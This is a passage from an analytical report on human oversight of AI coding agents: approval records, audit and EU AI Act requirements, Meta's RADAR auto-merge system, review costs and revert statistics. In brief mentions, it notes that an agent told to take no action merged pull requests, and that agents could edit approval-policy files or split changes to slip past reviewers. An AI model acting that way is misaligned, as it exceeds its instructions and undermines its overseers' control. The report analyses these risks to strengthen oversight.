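Long written reviews used to be reasonable evidence of effort. On 14 October, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. If an agent drafted these reviews, their length shows very little about how closely the engineer looked at the code.

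Counting approvals can also exaggerate the amount of review. Between 28 September and 16 October, later changes to the code cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and reviewers approved nearly all of those pull requests again. In 29 cases the only change was an update from the main code. One engineer described the effort of approving the same work again as "close to zero". A repeat approval is useful confirmation that the reviewer accepts the latest version, but it isn't a second review.

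A GitHub approval can't be conditional. On 16 October an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. Requesting changes instead would have blocked both merges.

The engineers also described useful reviews. In one, the automated checks had passed, but a test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the edited lines. On the invoice ticket, the sales report is something outside the change that a reviewer could test it against.

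Public comments seldom show that kind of checking. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 6.5 per cent of 92,042 reviewer comments on agents' pull requests named existing code elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the study's method misses many such references. A reviewer may also check the sales report without mentioning it.

Records can also make a human decision look automatic. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found 33 cases in which a bot account merged a change after a person had finished reviewing it, so anyone who looked only at the merge would have concluded that no person was involved.

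Bashi AI is one company with a three-person engineering team, and Manji directed the agents, managed both engineers and wrote the study. The 27 per cent is therefore weak evidence about other companies. But any team whose agents log in as people will be unable to tell from its records whether a person or an agent acted.

### What SOC 2 asks for

Under CC8.1, SOC 2's broad criterion on changes, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures, among other steps (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). An accompanying point is that the company should have a process for approving changes before it implements them (reproduced in Cloudaware, *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*).

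Bashi AI chose to offer approval by a non-author as evidence that it meets the criterion, which doesn't require a second person to review code. The criterion also applies to changes made outside pull requests. A command that adds thirteen hours to every date in a live database changes data, so it needs an approval process even though no code reviewer would see it.

No auditor has examined the 71 approvals, so it isn't known whether they would satisfy one. The wording doesn't rule out approval by an agent, so a company could perhaps openly describe that as its process. Telling clients that a second person approves every change would be much harder to defend. Manji expects an auditor to test changes that reached customers and to read the approvals as the technical lead's own. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 approved changes had reached customers. Bashi AI plans to disclose the agents' role in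 the system description it gives the auditor.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

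The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring people for credit, marking exams and controlling safety in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Using an agent to repair an invoice page isn't one of them. If a team uses a coding agent to build recruitment software, Article 14 mainly concerns the recruiter who relies on the finished product and largely excludes the programmer who approves the agent's code.

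These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Technical standards are late as well. A company that follows an official standard under the Act can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, which a standard on oversight would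 have to do.

Awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were no more careful about approving the agents' actions.

Article 14 requires confirmation by two people for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two approvals from two accounts, like those Bashi AI recorded, wouldn't prove that two qualified people had each confirmed the match.

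### Remedies and which ones teams have tried

Manji proposes several remedies and is candid that Bashi AI had tried few of them. The table shows the position on 19 October 2026:

| Remedy | What it would establish | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own account | Whether an agent or a person's account acted | Not at Bashi AI; another project did it that month |
| Count only approvals from a list of people | That an agent's approval can't satisfy the rule | Planned |
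| Record each decision where agents can't write | Who decided | No |
| Require approval and a passing check on the exact version merged | That nothing changed after approval | Yes, for all 263 merges |
| Recompute the evidence regularly from GitHub's records | Whether the rule held in practice | Once, for the study |
| Ask reviewers what they read and what they leave to agents | What an approval means on that team | Once, for the study |

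Separate accounts would have shown where the 71 approvals came from. GitHub's option to let Copilot approve pull requests does this by putting Copilot's name on the approval. But an agent's approval can still count when it comes from a separate account. On GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also review them, so the team needs a rule about whose approvals count. Manji suggests naming only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, and only people could change the protection settings.

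Instructions to agents are a poor substitute for human approval. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Bashi AI later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text that a later session might not receive.

A record of human approval is useful only if an agent couldn't have written it. If an agent writes in the review that a person agreed, that is only the agent's claim. The simplest solution is for the person to approve the pull request from an account that no agent can use. The team should also agree on what approval means. It might require the approver to read every line or only to check the agents' findings, and an auditor could work with either as long as the team has written it down.

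Matching approvals to exact versions is the best-tested remedy, and ordinary branch protection provides much of it. Recomputing the results separately also checks the branch protection settings. Doing this for Bashi AI's 786 merged pull requests took about a thousand automated requests to GitHub, few enough to repeat every week.

None of these measures shows how many faults the approver would have caught, which is the *h* in the escalation rule. A person with a private account and a clear duty can still approve the invoice change without thinking of the sales report. To estimate *h*, a team would have to test its reviewers, for instance by planting known faults in a few pull requests that can't merge and counting how many the reviewers catch.

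## Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

When reviewers approve changes without reading them closely, a team can give them fewer to review by having software merge the changes least likely to do harm. People review the rest. This applies the escalation rule to finished changes, using each change's predicted risk instead of the agent's confidence in its own work.

Meta runs a large system of this kind called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the company was producing code faster than people could review it. In a year, the average number of lines of code in a change merged by a person grew by 105.9 per cent. The number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of that rise. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer's output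 roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

### RACER, an agent for routine changes

Some changes that reach RADAR come from RACER (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring), an agent for well-defined chores such as removing dead code, fixing style warnings and writing tests. Each job follows a runbook, a stored prompt with the instructions and limits for one kind of change. RACER edits the code in a sandbox, runs checks and submits the result. It tries again if a build or test fails, and revises its work when a reviewer comments. It can also find work from code-quality dashboards, create the tasks and assign reviewers.

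At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59 per cent of them without human revisions. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so most of the changes it reviews must come from sources other than RACER, including ordinary scripts and people.

### How RADAR decides

A change goes through these steps, and one that fails a check goes to a person:

1. **Source.** RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. A script that makes a fixed, mechanical edit can have blanket approval, because somebody has already vetted the script. Changes written by a language model need individual checks.
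2. **Eligibility.** Rules exclude open-source code and code covered by SOX, the American law on companies' financial reporting. A RACER runbook needs a clean recent record and has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Human authors need a suitable role or enough recent changes, and must belong to an on-call rotation.
3. **Risk score.** A model trained on past changes estimates how likely this one is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, which is a failure in the live system. RADAR accepts only changes that rank among the safest.
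4. **Language-model review.** A second model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A likely bug, a security hole or a large structural change rules out automatic approval.
5. **Automated checks.** The tests and code analysis must give acceptable results.
6. **Delay and merge.** An agent's change waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it, and then merges.

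The limit on the risk score depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Changes that meet the risk limit |
|---|---|
| A person | The safest 5% by default |
| An AI source without special approval | The safest 20% |
| A RACER runbook on the approved list | The safest 50% |
| A fixed script with blanket approval | No individual limit |

The limit is probably strictest for people because they can make any kind of change, whereas a runbook makes only one kind and has a track record. These settings are common, but each organisation within Meta can choose its own.

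Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right at each confidence level, so a confidence score of 8 out of 10 may not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right. The delay before merging matches level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It is a weaker safeguard than an approval because a change will still merge if nobody has looked at it.

The last step is different for human authors, who can merge a passing change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, which is called a deferred review. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague. A deferred review saves the author time, but a fault may affect customers before the reviewer finds it.

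### Two changes sent through RADAR

In this invented example, RACER removes a function that nothing seems to call, and an engineer changes how a payment calculation rounds fractions of a cent.

| Step | Removing dead code | Changing the payment calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A runbook on the approved list | A person |
| Eligibility | Passes | Fails if the code is marked as covered by SOX; suppose nobody has marked it |
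| Risk score | Among the safest 30%, so it meets the 50% limit | Among the safest 40%, so it misses the 5% limit |
| Language-model review | Safe category, confidence 9 out of 10 | Would probably fail here too, because the change alters business logic |
| Automated checks | Pass | Pass, but this can't make up for the risk score |
| Result | Merges after the delay unless someone objects | A colleague reviews it before it merges |

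The first change could still break the year-end tax program. If that program looks the function up by name, a code search may not find the connection, and the tests may not run the program.

The invoice ticket is harder to sort than either of these. The agent's edit to the date function is a few lines long and passes its tests, so it might get a low risk score. Neither a rule protecting the sales report's file nor code-owner review would catch it. RADAR would stop the change only if the language model detected that the report uses the same function.

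### What Meta's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

Much of the gap comes from RADAR choosing safe changes to review. In the next example, also invented, RADAR is a worse reviewer than people. Of the safe changes it reviews, 1 per cent later need reverting, compared with 0.5 per cent of those reviewed by people.

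| | Merged by RADAR | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes | 4,000, of which 40 reverted | 1,000, of which 5 reverted |
| Risky changes | None | 5,000, of which 175 reverted |
| Revert rate | 1% | 3% |

RADAR's revert rate is a third of the human rate, as at Meta, even though it doubled the reverts among the changes it handled.

The risk score alone could account for much of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, even before any review.

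The safety figures also count changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge. If none of those ever merged, and Meta counted only merged changes in the comparison group, RADAR's merges would have about half the revert rate of other changes, instead of a third, and about a thirty-first of the incident rate. The paper also doesn't break the figures down by source, so they could mostly reflect changes made by fixed scripts and be weak evidence about code written by agents.

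To measure the effect of human review, Meta could take changes that had passed every check and send a random half to a person before merging. The two groups would carry the same risk on average, so a difference in reverts would reflect the review rather than how the changes were selected. The reviewers' comments would also show which faults RADAR had missed.

The trial would detect a rise in reverts much sooner than a rise in incidents. If 0.5 per cent of the changes people reviewed were reverted, about 4,700 changes in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. At five minutes a change, people would spend about 390 hours reviewing their group. If one change in 10,000 caused an incident, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 changes in each group.

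Meta also relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.31 per cent of eligible changes and conclude that safety didn't suffer. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their safety figures cover the whole period, so the data can't show how relaxing the limit affected approvals or safety.

The paper also reports that RADAR cuts the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be right, because a cut of 100 per cent would reduce the time to zero. If human-reviewed changes take 330 per cent longer, the real reduction is about 77 per cent, and if they take 3.3 times as long, it is about 70 per cent. The paper gives no times in hours that would show which is correct. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 per cent lower.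 Simpler changes are usually quicker to review, so RADAR may not have caused all of that reduction.

### How other systems divide the work

Other products and teams also let AI approve some changes, but they set the limits differently:

| System | What AI can approve | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch GreenLight | Pull requests from the project's own maintainers | Pull requests from other contributors |
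| GitHub Copilot | Changes in repositories and files that administrators choose | Required approvals everywhere else |
| Claude Ship | Whatever the team's written policy allows | Whatever the policy reserves for people |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Changes that a classifier rates as needing no person | Critical code, such as billing |

PyTorch is an open-source framework for building AI models. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight as an open-source take on RADAR, which excludes open-source code. In May, PyTorch's guidance (2026) still barred unreviewed AI-generated code from the main repository. GreenLight complies with that rule only if an AI review counts as review. Limiting GreenLight to maintainers means that someone who knows the project has at least chosen to submit the change.

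GitHub used to treat approval by software mainly as a loophole. In 2022 it added a setting to stop automated workflows from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise merge a change that nobody else had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). Copilot's reviews now assess whether a change is ready to approve, but only an actual approval counts towards the merge rules, and only where administrators allow it. Since August, Copilot has also been able to automatically review pull requests opened by its own cloud agent, so one product can both write and review a change (GitHub, 2026).

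Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a beta product, launched in November, that combines three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward fixes failed checks and responds to comments, and Claude Approvals applies the team's approval policy. The policy is a file kept with the code, and it can use Code Review's findings or categories of change that the team has described in ordinary language.

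According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can also set how many people must approve a change and whether its author counts toward that number. If so, the only human approval may come from the programmer who asked an agent for the change. Teams can begin in an observe mode, in which Claude Approvals posts its decisions but approves nothing.

The policy file also needs protection, since an agent that could edit it might remove the requirement for human approval of its own work. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to require a code owner's approval, which would protect the policy file if its owner is a person.

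Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human reviewers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says that some parts of the code always need a human reviewer. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the program that installs updates and the files that define automated checks among them. An agent's approval never counts as a human's for these parts of the code.

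From June to September, the team's merges more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, reverts would have risen by 20 per cent. The figures also don't isolate the effect of automatic approval, because the team uses several other checks and releases changes gradually.

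The web-hosting company Vercel divides changes more simply, into low and high risk. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how its agent first rated changes without affecting them. The team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the ratings matched its own assessments closely enough. Low-risk changes now get automatic approval, while high-risk ones still need human review. Matching the team's assessments is a useful test, but the agent will also reproduce the team's mistakes about what is risky.

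### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If similar models write and review a change, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20 per cent of bugs. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.03 per cent of bugs would get past five reviewers. If half of each reviewer's misses came from a blind spot shared by all five, about 10 per cent would.

After Claude had reviewed a set of changes, paddo had a model from another company review them too. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. In one case, the code counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

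These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request produced 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have appeared in commits made between the two reviews. The comparison also lacked a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Repeated test runs are more direct evidence of shared blind spots. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

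Adding a reviewer model from another company should therefore help, although about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so someone or something has to check them. Tests and risk scores also offer some protection because they don't depend on a language model's reading of the code. RADAR has both, but Adams and colleagues say that one organisation within Meta set its risk limit for automated changes so loosely that it effectively relies on the language-model review. This removes a check on the changes whose writer and reviewer are most likely to be similar.

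### What a risk score leaves out

A risk score predicts whether a change will cause harm, but not whether anyone needs it. Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem or hides a symptom. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), he writes that he knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. Automatic approval is easier to defend when a person has already decided that the work is worth doing, as with an approved runbook or a maintainer's own pull request. DataFusion has no such assurance about pull requests from strangers, and one account opened 12 there in under three hours.

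Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Wang names building shared understanding as one of its two jobs. The colleague who stopped the invoice change knew that the sales report used the date function, perhaps from reading earlier changes to it. If software approves those changes, fewer people will know about such dependencies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code.

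One reply is that people learn little from reviewing routine changes such as the removal of dead code. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, though they warn that this may change as RADAR covers more. They mention a network analysis in support but publish no figures from it. Human review may not spread much knowledge either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers' developers were already skimming many pull requests. A team could still spread some knowledge by having people read a sample of the automatically approved changes, chosen for what readers can learn from them about the system.

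### Small changes that add up

RADAR scores each change separately, but changes that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose one change removes a stored copy of yesterday's exchange rates because nothing has used it for a year. Another, merged the same afternoon, shortens how long the payment system waits for live rates. Whenever the live service is slow, the payment system now has no rates to use.

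Just before merging a change, Anthropic's team reruns its checks on the latest main code with that change applied. This would catch the problem if a test simulated a slow service. Releasing changes gradually would limit how many customers were affected. A quick revert would limit how long the fault lasted, but only after somebody had traced it to the combination of changes.

Splitting a large change into small ones can also get it past the rules. RADAR's language-model reviewer rejects large structural changes, but an agent could make the same change in twenty pieces that each look harmless. Daily limits on runbooks slow this down but don't measure how much the pieces together change the same code. A team could instead add up the automatic changes to each part of its code and have a person review them together once they are as large as a single change that would need review.

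## What human decision points cost

Merging low-risk changes automatically saves reviewers' time. Requiring a human decision also delays the work, interrupts the person who has to decide, and doesn't catch every error.

### Four costs on one ticket

Suppose the invoice ticket takes the agent an hour, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its change breaks the monthly sales report, which would cost $500 to put right. A person's time costs $1 a minute, and anyone who breaks off other work needs ten minutes to get back into it. All the figures in this table are invented:

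| | Permission prompts | Agent's questions | Review of the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 60 at 10 seconds | 2 at 3 minutes | 1 at 20 minutes |
| Time spent deciding | 10 min | 6 min | 20 min |
| Other work lost | 60 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| Time the work waits | Hardly any, if the programmer watches | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Chance of catching the broken report | 5% | 40% | 60% |
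| Expected loss from errors that pass | $95 | $60 | $40 |
| Total, leaving out the wait | $165 | $86 | $70 |

With no human decision, the expected loss would be $100, so the prompts make this ticket more expensive. Answering them all takes only ten minutes, but one arrives every minute, so the programmer can't concentrate on anything else while the agent works. If the programmer checked only every 15 minutes, they would answer one prompt each time, and the hour's work would take 15 hours. A copilot has neither problem because the programmer is already at the keyboard. It mainly adds reading time.

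Prompts are meant to catch other errors, such as a command that adds thirteen hours to every date in the live database. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of issuing that command and the damage would cost $50,000, a programmer who caught it as rarely as Anthropic's testers did (13.6 per cent of the time) would save $68 on average. Adding the $5 saved on the sales report brings the total to $73, just enough to cover the $70 of the programmer's time. Prompting only for database commands would still save the $68 and would interrupt the programmer at most once.

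If the questions and the final review catch the error independently, using both would cost $80, which is $10 more than the review alone. Adding the questions would save money if a broken report cost more than about $810.

The totals leave out the wait because its effect depends on who needs the change. A four-hour wait may do no harm if the next invoice goes out tomorrow, but if three other tickets depend on the new date function, it delays them too.

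### Why waiting grows faster than volume

How long a change waits depends on what else the reviewer has to read. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a change's arrival to the decision on it is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals both measured in changes per day. The model makes several assumptions:

- Changes arrive at random, at a steady average rate.
- One reviewer, or a team that works as one, takes them in order.
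- Review times vary at random (exponentially), with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- Nobody hurries when the queue is long, and no change comes back for a second review.
- The queue has settled into its long-run average.

Take a team that can review ten changes a day:

| Situation | Arrivals a day | Capacity | Mean time | Changes in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 6 | 10 | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
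| 51% more changes | 9.06 | 10 | 1.06 days | 9.6 |
| The same, with 40% routed elsewhere | 5.44 | 10 | 0.22 days | 1.2 |
| The same, if the routed changes were the quick ones | 5.44 | 7.5 | 0.48 days | 2.6 |
| 51% more changes, each taking 10% longer to review | 9.06 | 9.09 | 32 days | 293 |

If the number of changes rises by 51 per cent, as changes per developer did at Meta, the time more than quadruples. This is because the team uses its spare capacity to clear the backlog from a busy morning, and that capacity falls from four changes a day to less than one.

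Merging 40 per cent of the changes automatically brings the time back below its original level. This is the best argument for automatic merging, but it assumes that the remaining changes take no longer to review than the average. They usually do take longer, because the changes merged automatically are usually the easy ones. If the easy changes took half as long to review as the average, the team could review only 7.5 of the remaining changes a day, and the benefit would be smaller, though still large.

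The last row shows a weakness in the model as well as in review. No team would let a queue grow to 293 changes. Reviewers would start skimming long before that, which would shorten the wait but let more errors through, and a team that measured only waiting time would record this as an improvement.

### What teams report

LeadDev, a company that publishes and runs events for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45 per cent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Thirty-eight per cent said review cycles had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, while 25 per cent said they had sped up. Two-thirds said pull requests had grown.

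CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and it sells AI code review, so a bottleneck in review is good for its business. Many of the answers must also be impressions, since 24 per cent of respondents said their organisations track no review metrics. The results do fit the idea that reviewers skim when they fall behind. Although 82 per cent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58 per cent said they understand a change's intent but not every detail.

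Failed builds can be a bottleneck as well as review, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix them. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million workflows by CircleCI, which runs automated checks for software teams. Overall activity rose by 59 per cent, but the median team's throughput on its main branch fell by 7 per cent, and only 70.8 per cent of builds succeeded.

### Waiting times and review rounds

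Waits in public repositories seem very short. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7 per cent of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. An average over both groups would not represent either, and a team could lower it by reviewing less.

Merge times also depend on the kind of project. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. The median merge time was half a minute for OpenAI's Codex and 24 minutes for people, but in the more popular repositories, people's changes took a median of about ten hours. Three-quarters of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no GitHub stars, where there may be nobody else to review them.

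At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours as merges rose from 45 to 129 a week. The queueing model predicts such a rise, but the company also began enforcing approvals, changed its automated checks and merged changes one at a time. Manji therefore offers the figures only as context.

Changes that need another round of review also use up reviewers' capacity. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, reports on pull requests reviewed by Greptile, the AI review company he co-founded. People's pull requests averaged 2.21 rounds before merging, and the averages for four agents ranged from 2.11 to 2.46. At those averages, if every round took as long as the first, a team that could do ten reviews a day would finish only four or five changes. Size made far more difference than authorship. Changes under ten lines averaged 1.27 rounds,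 and those of a thousand lines or more averaged 3.54.

Review conversations about agents' code are also slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8 per cent more exchanges when people reviewed AI-generated code than human-written code. The agent writes some of those messages, so the reviewer's own work may not have grown by as much. The number of rounds will become a less informative measure of human effort as more rounds run without people. InfoQ reports that one pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds overnight.

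Anthropic's merge volume is an extreme case. Anthropic (2026) states that it averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May and merged over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak rather than an average, since Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even at 17,000 changes a day, spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would take about 700 people a full working day.

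### What errors cost after merging

Some errors pass whatever the team does, and the clearest sign of one is a revert. Gupta counted reverts among pull requests that merged between mid-March and mid-April 2026:

| Who wrote the change | Merged | Reverts per 1,000 | Files changed again by someone else within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25,948 | 1.19 | 5.7% |
| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 | 8.1% |
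| People | 674,880 | 2.72 | 10.0% |
| Cursor's background agents | 7,335 | 3.41 | 8.8% |
| Devin | 11,131 | 3.50 | 13.5% |

The last column covers April and only the roughly 40 per cent of pull requests for which Greptile had recorded file names.

Devin's revert rate is based on about 39 reverts and Cursor's on about 25, so either could differ from the human rate by chance. The rates for Codex and Claude are too far below the human rate to be explained by chance, but they don't prove that agents write safer code. Gupta suspects that people keep the riskier tasks for themselves, and notes that many of the "human" changes were probably written with AI too. Greptile's AI reviewer had also reviewed every change, so the rates may not apply to teams without an AI reviewer.

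Agents may also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. Greptile's AI reviewer flagged time-zone and date bugs 1.48 times as often per line of code on Claude's pull requests as on people's, and 2.09 times as often on Cursor's. The rates for Codex and Devin were below the human rate. These figures count keyword matches in the reviewer's comments, not confirmed bugs, but a team giving Claude the invoice ticket has some reason to check the dates carefully.

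Reverts alone are too rare to justify much reviewing. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 333 hours. If dropping them doubled the human revert rate, from 2.72 to 5.44 per 1,000, reviewers would have spent about 120 hours for each revert they prevented. Preventing a revert is rarely worth that much time, so most of the value of review must come from something else. The revert rate leaves out many faults that teams repair with a new change, and some faults, such as an invoice in the wrong month, may go unnoticed for a year.

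### Why studies of rework disagree

Researchers count those repairs by tracking code after it is merged, and their conclusions conflict. Popescu and colleagues found more rework within three weeks on agents' code than on people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises several other studies. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines lasted about as long as people's but needed more bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. If 10 per cent of people's pull requests needed one, about 15 per cent of agents' would.

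Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how far such results depend on the method. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and analysed the same lines in 88 ways. Several choices that look like technicalities changed the answer:

| Choice | What it did |
|---|---|
| Whether to include third-party code copied into a project | It made up 34.1% of people's lines and under 4% of agents'. Including it raised the share of people's lines that later changed from 30.1% to 50.3% |
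| Whether each line or each pull request counts once | Agents' lines lasted significantly longer when each pull request counted once, but not when each line did, because a few huge pull requests then dominated |
| Whether to treat lines in one repository as independent | If so, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. Allowing for lines that change together left 3 |
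| How to detect the reason for a change | A search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits |

Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot in this sample, lasted at least as long as code written by people in nearly every analysis. Comparisons within the same repository showed no difference between how long Devin's code and people's code lasted.

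Popescu and colleagues' result may partly reflect the kinds of repositories agents work in. In their sample, 40.5 per cent of people's pull requests were in repositories without stars, while the share for agents ranged from 52 to 76 per cent, depending on the agent. Code in a new personal project may well change quickly, whoever writes it.

A changed line isn't necessarily an error either. Sawada and colleagues, also summarised by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, found that developers most often modified AI-generated files to add features. Counting bug fixes comes closer to what a team wants to know, but only if the researchers can identify them reliably.

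The studies give some idea of who makes later changes to agents' code. In Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's data, people made most of the modifications under every method. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted only fixes, found that the agent that wrote the code made 69.6 per cent of them. An agent's fix still takes some human time if somebody has to review it.

These findings cover only code that had already merged, after whatever review its project gave it, so they don't measure what review prevents. Good agents, careful reviewers or both could explain why merged agent code lasts as long as human code, so a team can't infer that review is safe to remove.

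### What time accounts leave out

Wang says the Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. This is a sensible rule for cutting waste, but neither measure would show a loss of shared knowledge until much later, when nobody could explain, for example, why the sales report needs London dates.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior could write it, so review kept pace, and reading each other's changes also taught the team how the system fitted together. With agents, review no longer keeps pace. Fewer teammates may also be reading the changes, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that most often only the person who started the agent examines its pull requests.

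Junior programmers stand to lose the most when agents write the code, because they learn from review comments. A junior programmer whose colleague explains the sales report in a comment on their change remembers it next time. When an agent gets the comment instead, it corrects the code, and the programmer who assigned the ticket may never read the explanation.

Open-source projects face the same choice with newcomers. Rahman and colleagues' survey of reviewers cites research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49 per cent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7 per cent of commits. Reviewing their work yields little output per hour. A project that stopped doing so would save time now but have fewer people who might later maintain it. There are signs that this is starting. Afroz and colleagues, cited in the same survey, estimate that AI-generated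 contributions have made the merge rate of one-time contributors 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

Review also makes it clearer who is responsible. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and software merges it. Kerner reports that 48 per cent chose the person who requested the change and 14 per cent the person who approved it, so more than a third gave some other answer. A human reviewer is a second person who should be able to explain the change when something goes wrong. The requester may have written only a short prompt and never looked at the code.

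If the team stopped reviewing the invoice change, it would lose a chance to catch the error. The programmer also wouldn't learn about the sales report, and no second person could answer the tax office's questions.

A team can get a rough idea beforehand by reading its last fifty reviews of one kind of change and counting how many led to a correction or explained something. The count may be low; before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, only 16 per cent of its pull requests received substantive comments. The count would miss anything that reviewers learned without commenting, so the team needs to ask them too.

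## How autonomy is extended and withdrawn

A team may decide to stop reviewing one kind of change after finding that its past reviews produced few useful corrections. Many people never make such a decision and check an agent's work less as they get used to it. Other organisations set out in advance how many cases must go well before people reduce their oversight, and what would make them increase it again.

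### How users drift towards less approval

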